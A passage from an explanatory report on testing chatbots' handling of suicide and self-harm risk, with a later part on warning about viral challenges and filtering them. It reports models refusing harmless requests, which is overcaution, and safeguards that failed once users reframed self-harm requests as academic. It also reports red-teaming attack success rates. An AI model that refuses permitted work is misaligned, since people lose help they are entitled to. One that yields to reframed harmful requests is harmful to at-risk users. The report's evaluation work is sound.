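| No risk: chatbot overreacts | 1 of 50 (2%) | 9 of 50 (18%) |

This chatbot makes both errors more often with stories, so it is worse at telling dangerous stories from harmless ones. Making it quicker to react would reduce the misses but cause more false alarms. If it had never overreacted to stories, the likely explanation would be that it treats all stories as harmless, and a lower threshold for stories might help. A test with only risky items would show a 28 percent miss rate in both cases.

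Test pairs that present the same risk in a story and in a direct message are hard to write well. The story is usually longer, so the chatbot may miss the risk because of the length rather than the fictional framing. Testers can pad the direct message to match, and ask a clinician to confirm that the risk is the same in both.

Testers need to decide in advance which replies count as errors. Refusals, scripted helpline messages and needless questions are all overreactions, but a needless question does much less harm, so testers should count it separately. A model can also fail to notice a risk, or notice it and do too little. *DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026) tested 25 models on 718 conversations about suicide and self-harm. In 35.3 percent of the conversations in which a model fully recognised the crisis, it still left out at least one step that clinicians had specified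 for getting the person help, a failure that better detection wouldn't fix.

Overall rates can hide large differences between users. Arif, Borah and Mihalcea (2026), in *The Age of Curiosity Meets the Age of AI*, asked 13 models the same questions with no sign of the user's age, with hints that a child was asking, and with an instruction that the user was aged 7 to 11. On a five-point scale, the hints raised the average score by 0.89 and the stated age raised it by 1.67. Scores were significantly lower in Urdu than in English, mainly because of the smaller models. The models in DistressBench met 74.2 percent of the weighted criteria in single exchanges and 68.5 percent in longer conversations, but the conversations were different, so length may not explain the whole gap. A developer should report both error rates for each age group, language and conversation length, and the number of tests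 behind each rate.

### When the user changes the stated purpose

In *'For Argument's Sake, Show Me How to Harm Myself!'*, Schoene and Canca (2025) tested six chatbots with conversations in which a user first asked about harming themselves. Later in the conversation, the same user described the purpose as academic or hypothetical without taking back the first request. The chatbots were Perplexity AI, Gemini Flash 2.0, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Pi AI, and the paid and free versions of ChatGPT-4o. Safeguards failed in four of the six for self-harm and in two for suicide.

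The paper's introduction says that five chatbots failed at least one test, but its results table shows four. The table includes Claude among the four, although the text says it gave only general information and no explicit methods. The paid version of ChatGPT-4o failed both tests, while the free version passed both. Different settings or chance could explain this, since the paper doesn't report repeated runs. The results show that stating a new purpose could switch safeguards off, but they are a poor basis for ranking the chatbots.

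Newer models do much better on the same test. *Beyond Simulations* repeated it 100 times per scenario, and GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2, DeepSeek V3, Gemini 3 Flash and Kimi K2 gave safe replies nearly every time. However, Schoene and Canca had warned OpenAI, Google, Perplexity and Anthropic before publishing, so some developers may have fixed these particular conversations rather than the general weakness. A different excuse still made harmful replies more common in most of the same models. The test also included no students with a real essay to write, so it can't show whether the newer models also refuse more harmless questions.

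### From XSTest to current tests

Tests for overreaction largely began with XSTest, which Paul Röttger and colleagues released in 2023. It has 250 safe questions, many of which contain alarming words, such as a question about how to kill a computer process, and 200 unsafe questions for contrast. A model that reacts to words alone will refuse many of the safe questions. XSTest was a good idea, but its questions are short, and a person in distress rarely sends just one clear question.

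*Beyond Over-Refusal* (2025) extends the approach to 340 safe prompts of 12 types and adds longer conversations. In one, a model helps with a language lesson for several turns and then refuses a harmless request. Stanford AIMS Lab's *OR-Bench* gives results for 26 models on safe but sensitive prompts and on toxic ones. It detects refusals by matching typical phrases. This takes little compute, but it can count a scripted helpline message as an answer if the message contains none of those phrases.

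*RefusalBench*, which covers biology rather than self-harm, shows why tests should measure both missed risk and overreaction. Nine models refused at least 95 percent of clearly dangerous prompts, but their refusal rates for harmless prompts ranged from 3 percent for Grok 4.20 to 91 percent for Kimi K2.6.

Questions about suicide produce a similar spread. *Beyond Simulations* tested seven models on 30 such questions, which clinicians had sorted by risk, and asked each model every question 100 times. The table shows how often each model answered directly.

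| Model | Very low-risk questions | High-risk questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 100% | 33.6% |
| GPT-5.1 | 100% | 78.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 56.2% |
| Kimi K2 | 63% | 2.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 52.5% | 0% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 35.8% | 0% |
| Ash | 5.3% | 0% |

Ash, Gemini and DeepSeek look best in the high-risk column, and GPT models look best in the other. Subtracting the second column from the first, much as RefusalBench does with refusals, puts GPT-5 first with 66 points and Ash last with 5. But this gives both errors equal weight, which few people would accept for suicide. A direct answer also isn't always wrong, and a mental health app may have good reason to ask why someone wants to know.

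Fiction has had less attention. *The GenAI4IDN Benchmark 3.0* (2026) tests AI tools for designing interactive stories. In its tests, OpenAI's GPT image 2 refused to draw a map for an escape from a mental hospital, and Claude Fable 5 refused four harmless prompts that a filter had labelled as a cybersecurity violation. Trying again didn't help. A company that tested only its suicide safeguards would miss these refusals, and a young writer would still be left without help on the story.

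### What the teenage and mental health tests show

The 2026 tests of young or distressed users mostly measure one error:

| Source | Users | Scores | What the score leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mock and colleagues | Simulated 13- to 17-year-olds | With a teen-aware prompt, failure rates ran from 7.5% (Muse Spark 1.3) to 43.6% (Gemini 3.6 Flash) | A separate rate of overreaction |
| Rein and colleagues | Invented adults and under-18s in distress | Muse Spark 1.2 met 88.4% of weighted criteria; the median model met 71.4% | Users who are not in distress |
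| Arif and colleagues | Invented children aged 7 to 11 | Between 2.74 and 3.31 out of 5 with no sign of age; up to 4.98 with the age stated | Separate rates for the two errors |

The failure rates in the first row come from a strict count. Mock and colleagues wrote roughly nine versions of each scenario and counted a chatbot as failing a criterion if it failed in any of them, so more versions meant more chances to fail. By this count, the overall failure rate without the teen-aware prompt was 43.3 percent. It was only 20 to 24 percent in the individual conversations they used to compare teenagers who accepted help with those who declined it. Those conversations are a selected group, but the 52 percent failure rate for indirect suicide risk probably also overstates how often a single conversation goes wrong.

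Arif and colleagues included harmless questions and recorded overreactions, but one of their failure categories combines "inappropriate escalation" with enabling harm. These are opposite errors, so a fall in that category could mean fewer overreactions, fewer dangerous replies or both. Their results for self-harm are clearer, with 83.8 percent of replies to those questions being refusals without adequate guidance when there was no sign of the user's age.

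Herlin reports in *We Tested 32 AI Models for Child Safety* that the average model failed nearly half the scenarios in KORA, another child-safety benchmark. KORA's stated limitations are that its children are simulated, its conversations are short and its tests cover only US English. *K-Bench* (2026), a test of high-risk mental health conversations, found that leading models assessed several kinds of risk consistently, while weaker ones often failed to explore risk.

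### What developers report

Anthropic published both rates for its Claude 4.5 models. Opus 4.5 replied appropriately to 98.6 percent of clearly risky messages and refused 0.075 percent of harmless requests on subjects such as suicide prevention research. A refusal rate that low implies at least about 1,300 test requests. But the rate may not count a needless helpline message in reply to a short story, because that may not be a refusal. Anthropic put fiction in a separate group of ambiguous requests.

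Later models have not improved steadily. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 very rarely refused harmless requests, but in some ways replied worse than earlier models to users discussing suicide and self-harm. It says it largely fixed these problems by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions in its own app. Mythos 5.1 also rarely refused harmless requests, but Anthropic reports that the model gave undesirable replies to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models.

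Safety test results can depend on the system prompt, so it matters whether a company tested its model with one. Anthropic found that Claude Opus 5 handled harmful requests better in Anthropic's app than without a system prompt. A company that builds a homework helper on the model alone can't assume it will get the app's results.

OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra handles unsafe requests more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol, refuses fewer harmless ones, and applies its limits for under-18s more consistently. In 2025, OpenAI scored GPT-5 on mental health mainly by whether it avoided producing content that company policy forbids. On a strict reading, a model could pass that test by refusing everything, so the test could miss overreaction.

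OpenAI distinguishes prepared tests, which use very long conversations close to a worst case, from measurements of live use, which show how common a problem is. A 5 percent failure rate on the prepared tests therefore doesn't mean that 5 percent of users get a bad reply.

### How instructions shape what testers find

Developers also use red-teaming, in which people or models try to make a system fail. In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) reviewed 228 examples and found that instructions ranged from a single line to several hundred words. They then had a model rewrite five real sets of instructions into 45 versions for different harms. The same model used each version to attack five target models, making 22,500 attacks in all.

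The attacks succeeded 21.7 percent of the time when the instructions included examples and 14.4 percent when they didn't. They succeeded less often when the instructions defined the harm (15.1 percent) than when they didn't (18.7 percent). For psychological harm, very specific instructions worked slightly better than broad ones, but for physical harm they worked worse. Changing the kind of harm shifted the odds of success by a factor of about 1.24, nearly as much as changing the target model (1.31).

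The effects of examples and definitions are less certain than the others because the estimates come from only five original sets, which also differed in other ways. Still, given the study's results, "our red team found few problems" is hard to accept as evidence of safety unless the company also describes what it asked the team to look for.

All these attackers were looking for harmful output, so none would have reported a model that overreacted to a harmless ghost story. A company could ask half its testers to get the chatbot's help with a real goodbye note, and the other half to find a harmless school story that the chatbot refuses to help with. If both groups get the same time and equally good examples, the company has a fairer chance of finding both errors.

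### Simulated teenagers, model judges and clinicians

Most of these tests rely on invented users, and risk may be easier to detect in a simulated teenager than in a real one. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, Bentley, Belli and colleagues (2026) told a model to play users who disclosed little, some or much about their suicidal thoughts. Clinicians' ratings of the conversations matched the intended level of disclosure only 36.5 percent of the time. A test meant to measure how well chatbots detect hidden risk may therefore contain a good deal of open risk. The clinicians also rated the realism of the users' communication style at an average of only 2.9 out of 5.

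Clinicians rated the simulated teenagers in Mock and colleagues' study as mostly or very realistic, but no teenagers checked them. *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (2026) warns that simulations that fail to capture human behaviour can lead to invalid conclusions, and recommends comparing them with real dialogues. In tests for disguised risk, teenagers could also help write the harmless stories and jokes, since adults may not know what ordinary ones look like.

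A second model usually judges the replies, and it makes mistakes too. In Bentley and colleagues' study, four model judges caught between 77 and 85 percent of the replies that clinicians considered potentially very harmful. Judges can also refuse the task. Mock and colleagues had to replace Claude Sonnet 5.5 for part of their analysis because it refused to process other models' reasoning.

Model judges sometimes agree with clinicians more than clinicians agree with each other. The three judges in DistressBench did, and in *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health* (2026) the correlation was 0.49 between a clinician and the judge but 0.41 between two clinicians. This doesn't mean the judge is more accurate than the clinicians, because a judge whose ratings are near the clinicians' average will tend to be closer to each clinician than they are to each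 other.

Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, asked three psychiatrists to rate 360 chatbot replies. Their reliability ranged from 0.09 to 0.30, where 1 is perfect agreement, and they disagreed most about suicide and self-harm. In interviews, one put safety first, another cared more about keeping the person engaged, and the third emphasised culture. The first two could easily disagree about whether a helpline message to the fifteen-year-old is good care or an overreaction.

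Clinicians in Bentley and colleagues' study agreed much better, at 0.77, probably because they had training and a detailed form. A strict form makes ratings consistent, but it can't show which approach is right. Even with the form, the most common disagreement was between a clinician who rated a reply as best practice and one who saw a high potential for harm. Testers should publish how often that happens along with the majority's verdict.

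### How many tests are enough

Suppose a company runs 300 independent tests in which the risk is real, and its chatbot misses none. A chatbot that misses 1 in 100 such cases would still get a perfect score about 5 percent of the time (0.99^300 ≈ 0.049), so the company can say with 95 percent confidence only that the true miss rate is below about 1 percent.

If a model misses no cases of risk in testing, dividing 3 by the number of tests gives an approximate upper limit on its true miss rate, at 95 percent confidence. Lowering that limit to 0.1 percent takes about 3,000 tests without a miss. According to Bentley and colleagues, OpenAI reported in 2025 that roughly 1.2 million users a week indicated a suicide plan or intent. A 1 percent miss rate would affect about 12,000 of them.

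The tests must also be independent. If the 300 tests are 10 conversations repeated 30 times each, and every repeat gives the same result, the company has effectively run 10 tests. With no misses in 10 tests, the true miss rate could still be as high as 26 percent. Even with 300 independent tests, if the judge detects only 80 percent of misses and finds none, the true rate could be as high as about 1.25 percent instead of 1 percent.

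The 200-item set from the start of this section can show that the frame has an effect if the effect is large. Suppose the chatbot missed the risk in both versions of 2 situations, only in the direct message in 2, and only in the story in 12. The comparison depends on the 14 situations where the results differed. If the frame made no difference, a miss in each of these would be equally likely to fall in either version, and a split at least as uneven as 12 to 2 would happen about 1.3 percent of the time. This is McNemar's test, which Goel and colleagues used to compare replies to the same disclosure under different instructions. In this example the frame almost certainly matters, but the size of its effect could be anywhere between 6 and 34 percentage points.

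The set has too few pairs to establish a small effect. If the chatbot had missed the risk only in the story in 5 situations and only in the direct message in 2, a split at least that uneven would happen by chance 45 percent of the time. Testers would need roughly 470 pairs to detect a 5-percentage-point difference reliably, assuming the two versions give different results in 15 percent of pairs.

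A test set of about 200 items, half of them risky, is too small to measure miss rates for subgroups. Two age groups, two languages and two conversation lengths make eight combinations, with only 12 or 13 risky items in each. If a detector misses none of 12 risky items, its true miss rate could still be as high as 22 percent, at 95 percent confidence. Because half the items are risky, the set also can't be used to estimate what share of flags would be correct among real users, where risk is far less common.

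Ranking models takes even more data. With 718 conversations, Rein and colleagues could reliably tell apart the models in only 11 of the 24 adjacent pairs in their table.

### A checklist for reading a safety claim

1. Does the developer give both error rates, from the same version of the model?
2. What counted as a miss, and did needless helpline messages and questions count as overreactions?
3. Did the test include stories, dares and role-play, each with a matching direct message and a harmless version?
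4. How many different risky situations were there, leaving out repeats? If there were no misses, divide 3 by that number.
5. Are there separate results for under-18s, for each language and for long conversations, and how many tests is each based on?
6. Did the developer test the product that young people use, with its filters and system prompt, or only the model?
7. Do the figures describe worst-case conversations or a random sample of real ones?
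8. Who wrote or played the users, and did any teenagers check them?
9. Who judged the replies, how many bad ones did the judge miss, and how often did clinicians disagree?
10. What did the red-teamers' instructions say, and did anyone have the job of finding overreactions?
11. Could the developer have seen the test before training or adjusting the model?

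## Warning people about a trend without spreading it

Tests like these take weeks to build and run, but when a new trend appears, parents and reporters want a response the same day, and the quickest one is a warning. In September 2022 the FDA warned Americans about a social media challenge in which people cooked chicken in NyQuil, a cold medicine. Snopes' *The ‘NyQuil Chicken Challenge’ Prompted an FDA Warning* (2022) found no evidence that more than a few people had done it, and concluded that it was probably a joke that the news had exaggerated.

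### What a warning can do

A warning gives people a name to search for, and this is its best-measured effect. According to figures TikTok gave Fox News, users searched the app for NyQuil chicken fewer than five times the day before the FDA's statement and about 7,000 times six days after it. That is a 1,400-fold increase, or about 140,000 percent, though Business Insider reported it as 1,400 percent.

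TikTok had an interest in showing that the FDA was to blame, and its figures don't separate the effect of the statement from that of the news coverage. Truth or Fiction, a fact-checking site, noted that Google searches jumped on 20 September, as news reports about the statement spread. Searches had peaked higher in January, eight months before the warning, so the joke could spread without one. Search figures also don't measure how many people took part, since most people who look up a disgusting recipe probably just want to laugh at it.

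Searches for Momo also rose after an official warning. Phippen and Bond, in *Children viewing internet content*, trace the British panic partly to a press release from the Police Service of Northern Ireland on 25 February 2019. The force had received no reports about Momo and acknowledged that it had no evidence the challenge existed. By the end of the week, people had searched for "momo" nearly 35,000 times, 45,000 percent more than in the previous seven days. That implies fewer than 80 searches the week before, which seems too few for a word that is also the name of a dumpling, so the count is probably incomplete. Tabloids were already running the story and celebrities then spread it further, so the police weren't the only cause.

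Warnings can also frighten children, though the evidence comes mostly from what young people say about hoaxes in general. In the survey TikTok commissioned, nearly a third of teenagers who had seen a suicide hoax reported a negative effect. The *SafeguardED Newsletter* from LGfL, which supports schools with technology and safeguarding, describes feedback from 130 London students after a recent scare. The volume and tone of what they saw online distressed them whether or not the threat was real. The Department for Education reports that children have contacted Childline, a British helpline, after parents or schools showed them upsetting content as a warning.

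These reports don't show how much of the fear came from the warnings and how much from the rumour. Avery (2019), in *Online Safety Alerts*, cites a rise in reports to Childline after the "killer clown" craze. But people really were dressing up as clowns to scare passers-by, so some children may have been frightened by the clowns rather than the publicity.

People have inferred two other effects of warnings. Avery, who wrote the advice for schools in Kent, argues that naming a trend can make children think everyone else is doing it. This is plausible, because people often copy what they believe to be common, but nobody seems to have measured it for a challenge. Parents may also believe a rumour more readily once the police repeat it. Phippen and Bond argue that this happened with Momo, but they don't measure how many people changed their minds. The Conversation's article on Momo notes that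 there has been little attempt to understand how online warnings make hoaxes seem true.

### What people posted about Blue Whale

In *Examining the Self-Harm and Suicide Contagion Effects of the Blue Whale Challenge*, Khasawneh, Chalil Madathil and colleagues (2020) studied what people posted about the supposed game. They searched YouTube for "blue whale challenge" and took the first 60 relevant videos that English speakers could follow, about 12 hours of footage. They also collected up to 30 of the top comments on each video, 1,112 in total, and 150 randomly chosen Twitter posts from February 2012 to February 2018. Two researchers coded everything separately, then discussed their disagreements.

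| Theme | Videos (60) | Comments (1,112) | Twitter posts (150) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raising awareness or discouraging participation | 83% | 28% | 69% |
| Sorrow for people with mental health problems | 47% | 11% | 3% |
| Criticism or jokes | 10% | 48% | 16% |
| Describing an experience or asking to play | 60% | 16% | About 1% |

A video could have more than one theme. Each comment was supposed to have only one code, but the theme counts add up to 1,146, probably because criticism of the game counts towards two themes. The percentages for comments are therefore approximate.

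The researchers then compared the videos with nine guidelines on safe messaging from the Suicide Prevention Resource Center, a US organisation. Four of the guidelines cover what a message should include: where to find help, the fact that suicide is preventable, warning signs and risk factors, and effective treatments. The other five advise people not to:

- glorify suicide or people who died by it;
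- make suicide seem common;
- present it as inexplicable or as the result of stress alone;
- focus on personal details of people who died;
- describe victims or methods in too much detail.

Only 8 of the 60 videos followed seven or more guidelines. Another 30 followed four to six, and 22 followed three or fewer. The researchers conclude that most videos broke at least half of the guidelines. The most common failings were leaving out effective treatments (90 percent) and not saying where to find help (78 percent). Three-quarters gave too much detail about victims or methods. Two-thirds made suicide seem common, for example by giving the number of supposed victims and the countries they came from.

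The paper's figures are slightly inconsistent. One video followed every guideline and none broke all nine, so the breakdown by video allows at most 22 × 8 + 30 × 5 + 7 × 2 = 340 breaches, but the counts for the separate guidelines add up to a little more. An error of that size would not change the main result.

Breaking a guideline isn't always dangerous. A calm video explaining that nobody has confirmed the game would break one if it didn't mention treatment, but it might be just what a frightened child needs. The 45 videos that gave too much detail are more worrying. Fifty of the 60 videos tried to raise awareness, so at least 35 of those 50 gave too much detail, even if all ten others did too. This means many people who wanted to discourage participation described what they wanted viewers to avoid.

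The 60 videos had 47 million views in total, 97 percent of them on the 20 most watched. Half of those 20 followed three guidelines or fewer. Only five of the 60 videos required viewers to prove their age.

Khasawneh and colleagues did not measure how any of this affected viewers, and they knew of no study that had. They based their concern that such videos could spread self-harm on research into newspapers, films and television. They studied only public posts that used the challenge's name, so they would have missed people at risk who used private accounts or other hashtags.

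*#chatsafe 2.0. updated guidelines to support young people to communicate safely online* gives newer advice for young people who use social media, covering self-harm as well as suicide. The advice is based on agreement between professionals and young people rather than on tests of which messages are safest. The two groups sometimes disagreed, for example when the professionals did not want young people to take a very active role in supporting others.

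### The case against naming a trend

TikTok already removed suicide and self-harm hoaxes. In November 2021, Evans announced that it would also start removing alarmist warnings about them, because these could do harm by treating the hoaxes as real. Users could still post accurate information or try to calm people down. TikTok has a similar rule on its safety page for videos that discuss dangerous challenges. It removes them if they contain unfounded warnings meant to spread fear, show the harmful behaviour or explain how to do it.

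This policy makes sense when TikTok knows that a story is false, but on the first day it may not know, and a moderator could remove a child's true account of blackmail. TikTok also benefits when fewer people post videos warning parents that its app is dangerous. It should therefore publish how many warnings it removes and how many it later restores, which it did not do in its 2021 announcement.

In *Digital Ghost Stories*, a report on Momo for the British online safety charity SWGfL, Phippen and Bond argue that warnings raise curiosity and send people to the content that causes concern. Many public bodies, especially schools, felt they had to pass the warnings on and forgot to check where they came from. Phippen and Bond also question whether some organisations wanted to protect children or to gain recognition. In their article on Momo, they describe a primary school head who called an assembly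 to warn pupils about it, then told them not to search for it.

The same article covers an interactive horror game that a coroner linked to a teenager's suicide. Several police forces alerted schools, and the alerts reached parents through social media. Phippen and Bond call it irresponsible to imply that the game caused the death, because people had downloaded it more than two million times and there was no evidence that it had influenced anyone's behaviour. The number of downloads suggests that the game is harmless for most players, but it can't show whether the game affected this boy.

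The Welsh Government's *Advice for schools* on viral challenges and hoaxes recommends not naming a harmful challenge to pupils or parents, even if it is real. It suggests giving pupils advice they can use whenever something online upsets them, such as how to report or block it, or how to resist pressure from friends. *Sharing information about online challenges, games and trends*, by the British suicide prevention charity Samaritans, similarly suggests that adults let children show them what they are playing or watching, rather than ask about a particular challenge. LGfL adds that parents who ban one named app may wrongly think they have solved the problem.

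General advice is a good default, but it can be too vague for pupils who are already taking part in a challenge. If several twelve-year-olds at a school have been throwing each other in the air, they won't learn what could go wrong from a talk about peer pressure that never mentions throwing. England's advice, which allows schools to address a real challenge directly, works better here. The school can talk about throwing and broken arms without naming the challenge.

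### When people need to know the danger

The poison centres that issued alerts in 2026 had a strong reason to name the drug. Washington Poison Center sent *Significant increase in youth diphenhydramine overdoses* (2026) to the state's emergency departments on 23 April, seven weeks before the national advisory. The centre told clinicians to consider an intentional overdose in any patient with an unexplained, sudden change in mental state, such as confusion, and listed the tests to run and the seizure medicines to avoid. Doctors could not have used this advice if the alert had only mentioned a dangerous trend.

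MARI Poison Center (2025) had already written to school health staff about the drug, describing the severe symptoms and giving a number to call if they suspected a pupil had taken it. A school nurse needs this information more than pupils do, so writing to the staff directly was sensible.

The June 2026 public advisory from America's Poison Centers named the drug, listed symptoms and told families to store medicines out of children's reach. It gave no dose and mentioned "social media trends or challenges" without naming one. Wayne State University's *The Benadryl Challenge* put the challenge's name in its title. The national advisory seems the better model, because parents need only the drug's name to check the medicine cabinet. The challenge's name still appeared in the news, because ABC News ran its story on the advisory with a video about the "Benadryl Challenge".

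Naming the drug could still bring it to a suicidal teenager's attention, and nobody seems to have measured whether the 2026 alerts prevented or prompted overdoses. The argument for the alerts is that poison centres had recorded thousands of cases, and doctors and parents could act on the information. The FDA defended its NyQuil statement by saying that its routine monitoring had found social media trends promoting misuse of medicines, which is much weaker evidence than recorded cases.

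### What to do on the first day

A platform, school or model developer can use the same five steps. The steps combine the advice above, and nobody has tested them as a whole.

1. **Grade the evidence.** Decide whether each claim is unsupported, imitated after publicity or documented, and write down who checked it and how. If a particular child may be in danger, help that child before finishing the check.
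2. **Describe the dangerous act in general terms.** Name the hazard and the injury it can cause. Leave out the trend's name, instructions, doses, pictures and the number of supposed victims.
3. **Tell those who need to know.** Start with people who can act on the information, such as a school nurse, the parents of the children involved or the moderators on duty. Warn the public only if they can do something useful too.
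4. **Set a review date.** Two days is reasonable for a fast-moving rumour. Put one person in charge of looking at it again.
5. **Withdraw the warning if the evidence fails.** Send the correction to everyone who got the warning, and say plainly what was wrong. Deleting the original isn't enough, because people may have photographed or forwarded it.

The response depends on the grade and on who is responding:

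| | Unsupported suicide game | Documented stunt |
|---|---|---|
| School | Ask whoever reported it what the child has seen, and tell staff how to reassure pupils | Talk to the pupils taking part and their parents about the act |
| Platform | Look for posts older than the news, and remove threats and alarmist warnings | Remove videos that encourage the act, and look for copies under other names |
| Model developer | Check that the model reassures worried users without dismissing threats | Check that the model recognises the act without the name |

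The school could reply to the father's unsupported message about the phone game: "Thank you for telling us. We haven't found any evidence that this game exists, so please don't forward the message. Has your son seen it, or has anyone contacted him? If someone is threatening him, call me today."

If other parents are already asking, the school could write: "Some of you have asked about an online scare. We have found no evidence that it is real. If your child is worried, ask what they have seen or heard, and contact us if anyone is threatening them or telling them to do things." This message doesn't repeat the game's name or plot. INEQE Group (2025) advises schools to draft letters before a scare begins, and SWGfL's *Responding to Digital "Ghost" Stories* offers a general video for professionals to share instead of specific warnings.

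People need to be told to report posts without sharing them. In September 2026, threatening posts about a sinister Cat in the Hat alarmed American schools. Officials asked students and parents to report the posts but not share them, according to ABC News' *What parents should know about the 'Cat in the Hat'* (2026).

Sometimes the evidence is still unclear at the end of the first day. Suppose a hospital has treated one child for a serious injury, and a friend says the child was copying a video. The hospital could tell nearby emergency departments and schools immediately, without naming the trend, and wait for more evidence before warning the public. If other hospitals have seen the same injury, their replies will help grade the evidence.

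### Updating a filter

Adding a trend's name to a blocklist is the easiest technical response, but it would probably find hardly any participants. Of 150 Twitter posts about Blue Whale in Khasawneh and colleagues' study, 103 raised awareness and 24 were criticism or jokes. Only one or two described an experience (the paper gives both figures), and these tended to be stories about somebody else.

Some of the 103 posts were probably alarmist warnings of the kind TikTok now removes, but a filter on the game's name can't distinguish them from posts that debunk the story, or a frightened child from someone who wants to play. In the YouTube comments, 16 percent described an experience or asked to play, and one person asked for a link. That person may need help even if no game exists, so the name can be a reason to read a message but not to block it.

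A similar problem arose when TikTok put a warning label on some of the remaining NyQuil chicken videos. According to Business Insider, these videos mainly criticised the trend, so TikTok was warning viewers against something the videos already mocked.

Participants can change the name in seconds. The YouTube videos listed other names for Blue Whale, so anyone who found the usual one blocked would have known others to try. The table compares a name filter with a rule based on the act.

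| | Temporary name-based filter | Lasting act-based rule |
|---|---|---|
| What it looks for | The trend's name and known spellings | A dangerous act or threat, whatever people call it |
| Time needed | Hours | Days or weeks, including tests |
| Likely false positives | Worried children, jokes, news and debunking | Trained performers, safety lessons and fiction |
| Likely misses | People who use another name or none | Acts that nobody foresaw or that the post doesn't show |
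| What a match should do | Show accurate information or prompt a review | Trigger the usual response to that act |
| When it ends | On a set date, unless someone renews it | When a better rule replaces it |

A name filter is most useful for searches, because the name may be all a person knows. TikTok sent people who searched for NyQuil chicken to a page about hoaxes and dangerous challenges, which could help both a worried child and a curious one. A school can do the same on its own network. If the page shows only the word "blocked", a frightened pupil could conclude that the rumour is true, and pupils can get round the block anyway by using mobile data.

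Names can also help moderators find dangerous acts. Evans's 2021 announcement described a system that alerts TikTok's safety team when videos that break the platform's rules suddenly increase under a hashtag. A tag for food challenges may normally lead to recipes, so a sudden rise in dangerous videos there is worth investigating. The system first detects violations, then uses the name to find more, so harmless posts under the tag don't trigger an alert. In 2022, Evans wrote that TikTok had given dangerous acts and challenges their own policy category and was adding them to its reporting menu.

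Before renewing a name filter, staff should read a sample of the messages it flagged. If 98 of 100 matches are jokes or questions from worried children, the filter should stop sending messages for review. The search page for the name can stay for as long as people keep searching for it. If the other two matches involve a dangerous act that the lasting rule missed, staff should correct the rule and test it with the name removed.

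Accurate information usually helps a chat model more than a list of blocked names. Its training data may not cover a trend that began last week, so it could call a real stunt a myth or invent a history for a game that doesn't exist. The developer can add a short note to the system prompt with the evidence about the trend, the dangerous act and an expiry date.

Suppose a nine-year-old asks, "is the phone ghost real?? will it get my mum". The model could reply, "No, it's a made-up story, and it can't hurt your mum. Did someone send it to you, or did you hear about it at school?" If the child answers that someone keeps sending her messages saying she must hurt herself, the model should tell her not to do it and to show the messages right away to an adult she trusts. The developer should test both conversations before adding the note.
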